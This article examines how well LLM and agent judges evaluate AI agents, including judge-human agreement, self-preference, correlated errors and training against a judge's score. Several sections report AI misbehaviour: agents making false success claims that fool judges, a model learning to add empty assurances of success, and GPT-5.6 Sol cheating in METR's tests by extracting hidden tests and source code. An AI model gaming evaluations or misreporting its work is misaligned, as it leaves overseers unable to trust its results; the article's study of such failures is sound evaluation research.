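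In its original test, WebVoyager's judge agreed with human labels on 85.3% of runs, over 11 points more than it did with GPT-4o in Xue and colleagues' test. They attribute the weaker result mainly to false claims in the agents' replies, which led the judge to pass failed runs. The judge also received every screenshot, which may have been more than the model could handle.

WebJudge makes a model call for every screenshot, so long runs are expensive to grade. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a small model to select the screenshots and used a larger one for the other two steps. This version, WebJudge-7B, agreed with people on 87.0% of runs. Its training data included runs from three of the six agents, and its agreement on the other three averaged 86.0%.

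With o4-mini, WebJudge also estimated the agents' success rates to within 3.8 points on average. It correctly ranked OpenAI's Operator first and Claude Computer Use 3.7 second, well ahead of the other four. It ranked those four in a different order than human evaluators did, but their human-judged success rates were within three points of one another.

### More precise, but not more accurate

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on the trajectories from *AgentRewardBench*. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the earlier GPT-4o judge. The published rates for WebArena show that the higher precision came mainly from stricter judging. The table is calculated from those rates and covers 310 test runs, of which the experts passed 119.

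| Evaluator | Failures wrongly passed | Successes wrongly rejected | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 17 | 55 | 76.8% |
| Earlier GPT-4o judge | 45 | 13 | 81.3% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 37 | 21 | 81.3% |
| WebJudge-7B | 25 | 33 | 81.3% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 16 | 50 | 78.7% |

The earlier GPT-4o judge, WebJudge with GPT-4o and WebJudge-7B each made 58 errors, but with different splits between false passes and false rejections. WebJudge with o4-mini passed the fewest failed runs, but it rejected 50 of the 119 successful ones and made more errors overall. A developer collecting successful runs as training data might accept that trade-off. A developer estimating a success rate would do better with WebJudge-7B, because its false passes and false rejections are nearly equal in number.

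The rule-based checks have the lowest agreement on WebArena but the highest on VisualWebArena, a companion benchmark whose tasks involve images. By the same calculation, they reach 85% agreement there, while the four judges reach between 80% and 84%.

### The range of results in 2026

Studies from 2026 report both much higher and much lower agreement. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests web agents on copies of websites redesigned in the style of different eras. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines whether agents that work across several desktop applications can recover from earlier mistakes, and *TimeSage-EV* (2026) covers the analysis of data that changes over time. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) has coding agents prepare published neuroscience data for reuse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies customer-service agents on τ²-bench,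 the successor to τ-bench.

The last column gives the score of a judge that always returns the commoner verdict, where the published numbers allow it to be calculated.

| Study | What the judge did | Agreement with people | Fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishmam and Marino | Read, with a reference answer | 98.5% | Unknown |
| *TimeSage-EV*, factual claims | Read, with a reference answer | 98.4% | Unknown |
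| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Read, with a rubric | 93.8% | 75% |
| *TimeSage-EV*, quality | Read, with a reference answer | 76.0% | Unknown |
| Zhang and Branson | Investigated | 71% to 84% | 87% |
| Im, GPT-5.6 Sol | Read | 73.7% | 57% |
| Im, GPT-4.1 mini | Read | 60.4% | 57% |

The judges that investigated are near the bottom of the table, but they also had the most difficult material, so their position does not show that investigation lowers agreement. The studies differ in task, model and labels, so comparisons within a study, where most of these stay the same, are better evidence of why agreement varies.

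High agreement can also be easy to reach when few runs fail. In *TimeWarp*, a judge running on GPT-5.1 rejected 11 of the 768 runs that a "teacher" agent produced for training, since people had refined the plans that the teacher followed. Rule-based checks agreed with the judge on 99.87% of these runs, which is consistent with a single disagreement. But passing every run would have matched the judge on 98.6% of them. If the 200 runs behind the 98.5% figure contained as small a share of failures, that figure would be poor evidence that the judge can recognise a failure. Ishmam and Marino now score the benchmark with the rule-based checks, which cost less and always return the same verdict for the same run.

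### A reference answer

Zhang and Branson tested the same judges with and without a solution written by an expert. Coding agents received the data, code and text of eight neuroscience papers and had to convert the recordings into a common format, so that a simple program could predict an animal's behaviour from its brain activity. The agents had to make many choices themselves, and some mistakes were hard to see. For example, one agent averaged the recordings over intervals so long that much of the brain's activity disappeared from the data, yet the program's predictions improved.

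Two human evaluators rated 1,236 of the agents' decisions on a five-point scale from "incorrect" to "better" than the expert's solution. The correlation between their ratings was 0.607. Two judge agents, running on Claude Code and Codex, rated the same decisions. The correlation between the judges' ratings and the human ratings was about 0.25 when the judges had only the paper, its code and the task, and about 0.50 when they also had the expert's solution and notes on the decisions behind it.

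The first evaluator considered 159 of the decisions mistaken or worrying. The table shows how many of these each of the other evaluators caught. The agreement rates and kappas are calculated from the published counts.

| Rater | Mistakes caught (of 159) | False alarms (of 1,077) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 95 | 59 | 90% | 0.55 |
| Claude, with solution | 114 | 219 | 79% | 0.35 |
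| Codex, with solution | 137 | 332 | 71% | 0.30 |
| Claude, without solution | 45 | 87 | 84% | 0.22 |
| Codex, without solution | 89 | 234 | 75% | 0.24 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 87% | 0 |

The expert's solution helped Claude catch more than twice as many mistakes. It also led both judges to reject many acceptable decisions, often because these differed superficially from the expert's, a weakness that rule-based checks share. The solution lowered both judges' agreement rates, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show that Claude got better at catching mistakes. A rater that accepted everything would have had a higher agreement rate than all the raters except the second human.

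When given the solution, the two judges also agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.726) than either did with the human evaluator. They seem to have shared a standard slightly different from the human evaluator's, so a developer could not safely treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

### Concrete criteria

LLM judges agree with people more often on specific facts than on quality. In *TimeSage-EV*, a judge running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 300 answers by GPT-5.4 in three ways, and a person did the same. They agreed on 94.5% of verdicts about whether an answer covered the required points, 98.4% about whether its individual claims were faithful, and 76.0% about its quality. The gap remains after correcting for chance agreement, with kappas of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.67 respectively. The judge, answers and reference material were the same throughout, so this is fairly good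 evidence that agreement depends on the kind of criterion. But each answer had only one human label, so it is unclear how often two people would have agreed on quality.

LLM judges can have low agreement with people even when people agree with each other. In *OSWorld-Pro*, people could judge consistently whether a subgoal was feasible, but the LLM judge was reliable only about whether the agent had completed it. Completion usually leaves visible evidence in the record, but judging feasibility requires knowing what the application would have allowed.

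Developers can make criteria more concrete by splitting them into smaller checks. In *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two experts split broad requirements into single checks with explicit conditions for passing. An evaluation agent then inspects the trajectory and the final files to decide whether each check is met. Smaller checks are easier to judge, but, as on DevAI, one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole task. The tested agents met 70.0% to 85.7% of individual checks, but met every check on only 12.6% to 40.9% of tasks.

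The errors in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* fit this pattern. An agent passed a task if at least one of three attempts met every item of the rubric. Human judges passed 20 of 80 tasks. The LLM judge, running on GPT-5.6 Terra, passed 15 of those 20 and none of the others, so it agreed with the humans on 93.8% of tasks but missed a quarter of the successes. A judge can reject a good attempt by getting a single item wrong, but it passes a failed attempt only if it misses every unmet item. The scoring rule may therefore explain much of the judge's strictness.

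### The length of the run

Agreement between the older web judges and people fell sharply as Operator's runs on Online-Mind2Web grew longer. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots per task, which was too many for WebVoyager's judge to process, and Pan and colleagues' judge received only the last one. WebJudge's agreement with people stayed relatively high even at 80 steps, so the problem was partly how the older judges handled long records, which developers can change.

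Giving a judge the whole record does not always help. Im first gave his judge shortened transcripts and then repeated the test with full ones. Of the 120 conversations that people had labelled, 57 had been shortened in the first test. The judge's agreement with people on whether the agent had handled the request correctly rose only from 58.4% to 60.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These transcripts were short compared with Operator's runs, and missing text was not the judge's main difficulty.

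### Knowing what should have happened

The agents in Im's study talked to simulated customers and could change records in an airline's or a shop's database. In one conversation, the agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy did not allow it, and the conversation ended politely. The LLM judge passed the run, but the benchmark's program failed it because the final database did not match the expected one.

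The judge's consistency was almost no guide to its accuracy. Running on GPT-4.1 mini, it judged 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of the conversations, compared with 53.4% for a judge that passed everything. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the program failed.

The program can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations without seeing any automatic verdict. They initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 84.2% of cases, and settled the rest by discussion. Im then tested several LLM judges on the full transcripts, with and without the company's policy. He also tested a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. The agreement rates below are weighted to represent all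 2,160 conversations.

| Evaluator | Agreement on correct handling | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's program | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The transcript included the agent's database calls, so the judges could see that it had cancelled the reservation, but they had to work out that it should not have. Giving them the policy, which contained that information, made no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the good runs as well as the bad ones.

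The two-fact rule has an unfair advantage because the benchmark specifies whether a change should happen. The rule also missed errors in 25 conversations where the agent made a needed change but got its content or timing wrong. Still, it caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model, and none of the judges was significantly more accurate. A company could run the same check on its own logs if it can say in advance which kinds of request should change a record.

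None of the evaluators was good at judging whether an agent had followed the policy. They agreed with the final human labels no more often than a judge that always answered "compliant", which would agree 68.8% of the time. The two people also found this hard, agreeing on 65.0% of cases at first and on 74.2% after they narrowed the question to whether the final outcome complied.

Showing a judge the final state without telling it what that state should be seems to help less. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judge had an F1 of 66.7 when it saw neither a screenshot nor a text outline of the final page, and between 70.6 and 71.7 when it saw one or both. In *AJ-Bench*, giving judges tools to inspect the environment brought larger gains, about 13 points for each of two models, perhaps because the judge could look for what the task required instead of being given one page.

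### Where the 45% figure comes from

Im also cites a finding that judges detected 45% of the defects in trajectories whose final answer was correct. In the original source, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), that figure describes only one judge, running on Qwen2.5 14B, which read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk and a script that handles every request correctly. He then made 300 faulty copies of the script's runs, each with one known fault, such as issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. He tested the judges on these and 100 clean runs. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or the right referral to a person. The 45% refers to these hidden faults. In 50 of the 175, the fault was an invented promise in the reply, so the final answer was not strictly correct.

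The judge could not have detected most of the others. In 125 of these runs, the reply was exactly the same as in the clean version, so the judge received identical material in both cases. It flagged many of the faulty runs because it flagged many runs of any kind, including 33% of the clean ones. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

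The judge flagged runs with hidden faults only about five percentage points more often than the same runs without the fault (Δ = 0.048), so "45% detected" greatly overstates its ability to detect them.

The next table compares that judge with two others that read every step and had instructions to check each one.

| Judge | Hidden faults flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, request and reply only | 45% | 33% |
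| Qwen2.5 14B, checks each step | 77% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks each step | 98% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B found nearly every fault because it flagged nearly every run, including all the clean ones. Qwen2.5 14B improved mainly because it saw every step, and partly because it was told to check each one. Mohammadi separated these two effects in a further test. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 0 when the model saw only the request and reply, 0.69 when it saw every step but was still told to judge only the reply, and 1.00 when it was told to check each step.

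These faults were artificial, and the script's runs were short and tidy. Real agents make a different mix of mistakes, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Trust in the agent's own account

Qwen2.5 14B often missed invented promises in the reply, even when it checked every step. Mohammadi tested it with four such promises. The model flagged one every time but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs, although it had the full record, which contained nothing to support them.

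The web studies also suggest that an agent's own account can mislead a judge. The GPT-4o judge in *AgentRewardBench* accepted an agent's claim about a filter even though its input described the failed attempts to apply it. On Online-Mind2Web, the judge that received the agents' final replies did worse than WebJudge, which did not receive them. However, WebJudge also selected its screenshots and received the list of actions, so the replies may not explain the difference. Xue and colleagues did not report results for WebJudge with the final replies added, which would show more directly how much the replies mislead it.

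## Do judges err in favour of the agents they judge?

A judge that believes confident closing messages favours agents that write them. Grading more runs averages out random errors but doesn't remove this bias, and it can make a false difference between agents look more convincing. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their runs, but the judge's errors add five percentage points to the first agent's score. After 100 runs each, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by about seven points, so a careful developer wouldn't conclude much. After 10,000 runs each, chance typically moves it by only about 0.7 points, and the first agent appears clearly better.

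A judge can favour an agent because they are similar enough to share mistakes or a style, or because a developer has trained the agent to get higher scores from the judge. Nearly all the research on similarity between judge and agent concerns LLM judges that read short answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists agent tasks among those that still need study. It is therefore uncertain how far the findings apply to judge agents.

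### Separating self-preference from real quality

A judge that scores its own answers above other models' answers may be favouring itself, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that win rates cannot distinguish bias from real superiority. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap among ten judges between its scores for its own selections and for those of others, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. After the analysis allowed for quality and for two judges that hardly distinguished good work from bad, no significant self-preference remained. The judges varied considerably, though, so some may still have favoured themselves.

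Separating a judge's bias from the quality of its answers requires an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* uses three models from different developers, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as "gold" judges. It compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores the gold judges give the same answers. The gold judges may also be biased, so other researchers use maths, code and multiple-choice questions, where they can check which answers are right.

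Even with a known right answer, a vote for one's own wrong answer need not be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to recognise a correct answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and ask it to choose between its own answer and a better one.
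2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again.
3. They subtract the second result from the first. Only the difference counts as self-preference.

The table shows four judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The figures are average probabilities of choosing the wrong answer, and the middle column is the published total minus the published difference.

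| Judge | Its own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 points |

Llama 3.1 8B was as likely to choose another model's mistake as its own, but without the control it would seem to favour itself on a third of these questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was strongest in larger models, particularly those in the Qwen2.5 series. Asking the judge to reason before it voted did not reliably reduce self-preference, and on MMLU it tended to increase it.

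Most of the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the larger ones had made only about 50 mistakes that could be used in the test. The control may also remove too much. If the substitute answer came from a smaller model in the judge's own family, the subtraction would cancel any preference for that family along with the judge's ordinary errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which examines panels whose members never score their own answers, cites earlier studies that found such a preference, one of them after adjusting for the quality of the answers.

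### Twelve models grade one another

A developer can avoid the most direct kind of self-preference by ignoring every model's score for itself. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and scored every model's answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and answers in random order. The ranking used the 55,440 scores that models gave one another. All models received results from the same search service when answering questions about current events, but none could look anything up while judging, so they were LLM judges rather than agent judges.

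Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, though several did not. This gap is a weak measure of favouritism because it also reflects how generous a judge is. A judge that gives every answer a 9 where its peers give an 8 will also score its own answers one point higher than they do. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate leniency from a judge's preference for its own style.

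The method was also tested on two sets of questions with known answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, a model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with the scores its peers gave it and 0.538 with the scores it gave itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the correlation between accuracy and peer scores was 0.873.

The comparison on TruthfulQA supports leaving self-scores out, but it overstates the difference between judging oneself and judging others. Each peer score averages the scores of 11 judges, which evens out differences in their leniency, while each self-score reflects the leniency of a single judge. A fairer test would compare a model's self-score with the score from one randomly chosen peer. With only 12 models, the self-score correlation could also plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.85.

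Peer scores were less accurate for individual answers than for whole models. One author graded a sample of answers to the models' own questions, and on 540 of them the correlation between the author's grades and the average peer score was 0.520. Excluding self-scores doesn't make a panel neutral. A model can still improve its rank by scoring its rivals low, and peers can reward an answer that contains a mistake they would all have made.

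### Judges favour models that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined that last possibility. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. Simple agreement won't do, because two highly accurate models agree on most questions merely by being right. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

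κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. It takes account of the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost undecided between the same options count as similar even if their first choices differ. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has n options, then:

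c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. Unrelated models with this accuracy would both be right on 64% of the questions and happen to make the same mistake on about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If these two agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than unrelated models, and 1 means they always agree.

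Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's real accuracy and its similarity to each judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice versions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

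All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Some of this is legitimate, because good judges resemble good models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was significant for every judge, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. They do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and they know of no established way to do this.

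Shared mistakes could explain both this result and Roytburg and colleagues' control. A judge without a reference answer must rely on its own assessment of what is correct, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, whether or not it recognises the author. If so, a judge from a different developer would help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and hiding the judged model's name would not help.

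This remedy may also become less effective as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The study compared weaker and stronger models at one time, using only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish that agents' mistakes on long tasks have converged since.

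### How many independent votes a panel is worth

If judges make the same mistakes, adding more of them brings little new information. Suppose each of m judges has errors of the same typical size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore worth only this many independent judges:

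effective votes = m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

As m grows, the result approaches 1 / r, and no number of further judges can take it higher.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | None |
| 0.34 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.53 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The last row is an illustration, but the three above it correspond to measured correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority opinion of 100 people. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes.

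Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, they were wrong on 29. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

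Some of the correlation may come from the questions, since people often disagree about them. If the judges all chose a defensible reading that most people rejected, Kohli's method would count it as a shared error. Such disagreement probably does not explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a separate set of paired answers.

Using models from several developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) studied 21 combinations of model and prompt that judged labels for products in online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. According to the formula, a panel from one family could never be equivalent to more than 1.9 independent votes, while a panel from many families could approach 2.9. The actual panel was equivalent to about 2.6 and outperformed each of its members.

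Kohli's panels did not consistently beat their best judge, so whether a panel does seems to depend on the task and the judges. But a developer can identify the best judge only by checking every judge against human labels. Without those labels, using a panel at least reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula directly describes the variance of raw average errors only if the judges' errors vary equally. The formula also requires the correlation between errors, not between scores. The judges' scores in *Agents-as-Peers* had a mean correlation of 0.609, but part of that is agreement about which answers really were better. Using 0.609 in the formula would therefore treat correct shared judgements as mistakes.

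### A developer's models rate the developer's progress

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

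Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Claude agents may have written some of the records. If those agents overstated their work, and the rating model tends to believe accounts like its own, the index would be too high.

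The rise could not have come from the same rater wrongly placing a fixed share of all other work at AL4. If that share had been 10%, the February figure would have been at least 10%. But the rater may have had more opportunities for error by August, when most of the work was at AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. Suppose that 90% of the work really was at AL3 or AL4, and the rater placed one in ten AL3 tasks at AL4 but made no other mistakes. The true share at AL4 would then be about 19%, not 26%, which would still be a large increase since February.

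People could settle the question by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Outsiders may soon be able to do this, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to internal systems and data comparable to what its employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

### Training against a judge's score

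Some agents have an unintended advantage because they resemble the judge. Training can also create an advantage, deliberately or by accident, because it makes an agent repeat whatever earned a high score, whether that score came from good work or from a judge's mistake. The agent learns to cause such mistakes if that is easier than doing good work.

In an invented example, an agent that makes a real attempt at difficult coding tasks succeeds 30% of the time. The judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of ordinary failures. Occasionally the agent instead writes code that looks complete but does nothing, and submits it with a convincing report. The judge passes half of these imitations.

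| | Real attempt | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 0% |
| Share passed by the judge | 34% | 50% |

The imitation gets a higher score, so training makes it more common. If the agent eventually produces nothing else, its score from the judge rises from 34% to 50% while its true success rate falls to zero. Testing the judge before training would have given little warning. If only 2% of the runs were imitations then, the judge would have been right on about 89% of runs, compared with half after training.

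Whether an agent benefits from imitating success depends on how often the judge passes the most convincing failures, not on how often it passes failures on average. In the example, the agent is more likely to pass by imitating success than by making a real attempt if the judge passes more than 34% of imitations. If real attempts succeeded only 5% of the time, the judge would pass 14% of them, so the threshold would fall to 14%. A judge therefore has to be stricter with false work on hard tasks, where the agent has most to gain from it.

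Something similar happened in Qwen-AgentWorld, where the model being trained learned to add assurances of success that improved only its score. Roytburg and colleagues also list among the known failings of LLM judges that they can be manipulated.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can exploit a program as well as a judge. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

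| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide. Counting those attempts as failures could underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, or overestimate it, because any cheating that METR did not detect still counted as success. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

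METR's post does not establish why the model cheated. Training that rewarded passing tests is a plausible cause, but METR also believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

### What can limit the damage

One defence against optimisation is to hide some of the criteria, so that the agent can't aim for them or be trained to. METR found that this can fail. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The criteria therefore have to be inaccessible to the agent as well as left out of its instructions.

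A developer can also keep a source of evidence out of training. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), because doing so could teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR is somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection.

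Agents gain less from persuasive reports when the final state is checked, since saying that a refund went through does not change the database. The evidence for this is indirect. In *OpenComputer*, a program that inspected the application agreed with people more often than a judge that read the record did. In Im's study, a simple rule about database changes caught every forbidden change that people had found. But neither study trained an agent against its checks. An agent that can reach a test's answers can also produce the expected state without doing the work, as some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs suggest.

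Human audits can measure a judge's favouritism directly if people examine a random sample of each agent's runs. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, by contrast, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person, according to Mint. This is a sensible way to find serious incidents, but it can't show how many the system misses, because people see only the cases it ranks highest.

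A small random audit can reveal that an agent has learned to exploit a judge. If 5% of the runs that a judge passes are imitations, a person who examines 60 of them at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The person has to be able to recognise an imitation. The developer also has to repeat the audit as training continues, because the agent's mistakes change.

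## What can serve as the standard when agents outperform people?

The claim that judge agents stay useful beyond human ability assumes that checking a result is easier than producing it. This is clearly true for some tasks. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given number can take years of computing time, but a laptop can check a proposed pair instantly by multiplying them. If agents' work were always like this, people could keep testing judges, and judges could keep testing agents, however capable the agents became.

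Checking work can be easier than doing it and still be too hard for the judge. Approving work also requires more checking than rejecting it. A judge can reject a fifty-page proof by pointing to one false step, which a person may be able to confirm in minutes. To approve the proof, the judge has to be right about every step, and a person has to go through all fifty pages to confirm the approval.

### How hard is the check?

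People can be worse than an agent at a task and still check its results easily. Someone who fails to find an order in a shop's records, for example, can still recognise the right one when an agent opens it. WebArena's human baseline measures how well students did the tasks, not how well they could check someone else's work, so people may still be able to judge an agent that beats it.

Other results take experts a lot of effort to check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level mathematics challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review, and Scientific American expected vetting the submissions to take days. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five of its attempts were probably correct. Another attempt, which OpenAI had been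 confident in, turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's process had included exchanges between its model and ChatGPT to verify the proofs, but these evidently missed the error.

There are also results that nobody can check when the verdict is needed. No one can confirm today that a plan for a company's next ten years is the best available. Experts may also be able to check each piece of work but have too many pieces to check them all. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on a single day. If each took an expert five days to vet, one person would need about 16 years to vet them all.

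### Why agreement with people stops measuring accuracy

Suppose people are right in a share h of yes-or-no cases and a judge is right in a share j. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

The table shows the result when people are right 85% of the time.

| Judge | Judge is right | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
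| Independent errors, as accurate as people | 85% | 74.5% |
| Independent errors, much more accurate | 99% | 84.3% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 85% |
| Copies people's errors | 85% | 100% |

A developer who chose the judge that agreed most often with people would choose the one that copies their errors and rank it well above a judge that is never wrong. Training a judge to match human labels could have the same effect, because it rewards the judge for reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

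If a developer knew that people were right 85% of the time and that their errors were independent of the judge's, the formula would give the judge's accuracy from the agreement rate. Developers usually know neither. Without the assumption of independence, an agreement rate of 84.3% is compatible with a judge that is right anywhere from 69.3% to 99.3% of the time. The judge is at the low end if it shares all of people's errors and is wrong in every disagreement, and at the high end if all of people's errors fall among the disagreements.

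People can learn more by rechecking the cases where they disagree with the judge. With the 99% judge in the table, they would disagree in 15.7% of cases, and the people would be wrong in about 95% of those. In *Mind2Web 2*, a review of this kind traced most of the disagreements to human error. But rechecking works only if people can recognise the right answer once someone points out the problem. It also can't detect errors that the judge copies from people, because those errors cause no disagreement.

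### An answer key with errors in it

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which runs it, reported the first results of an AI-assisted review. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

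The corrected version appeared on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. This would be expected if the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong for every model.

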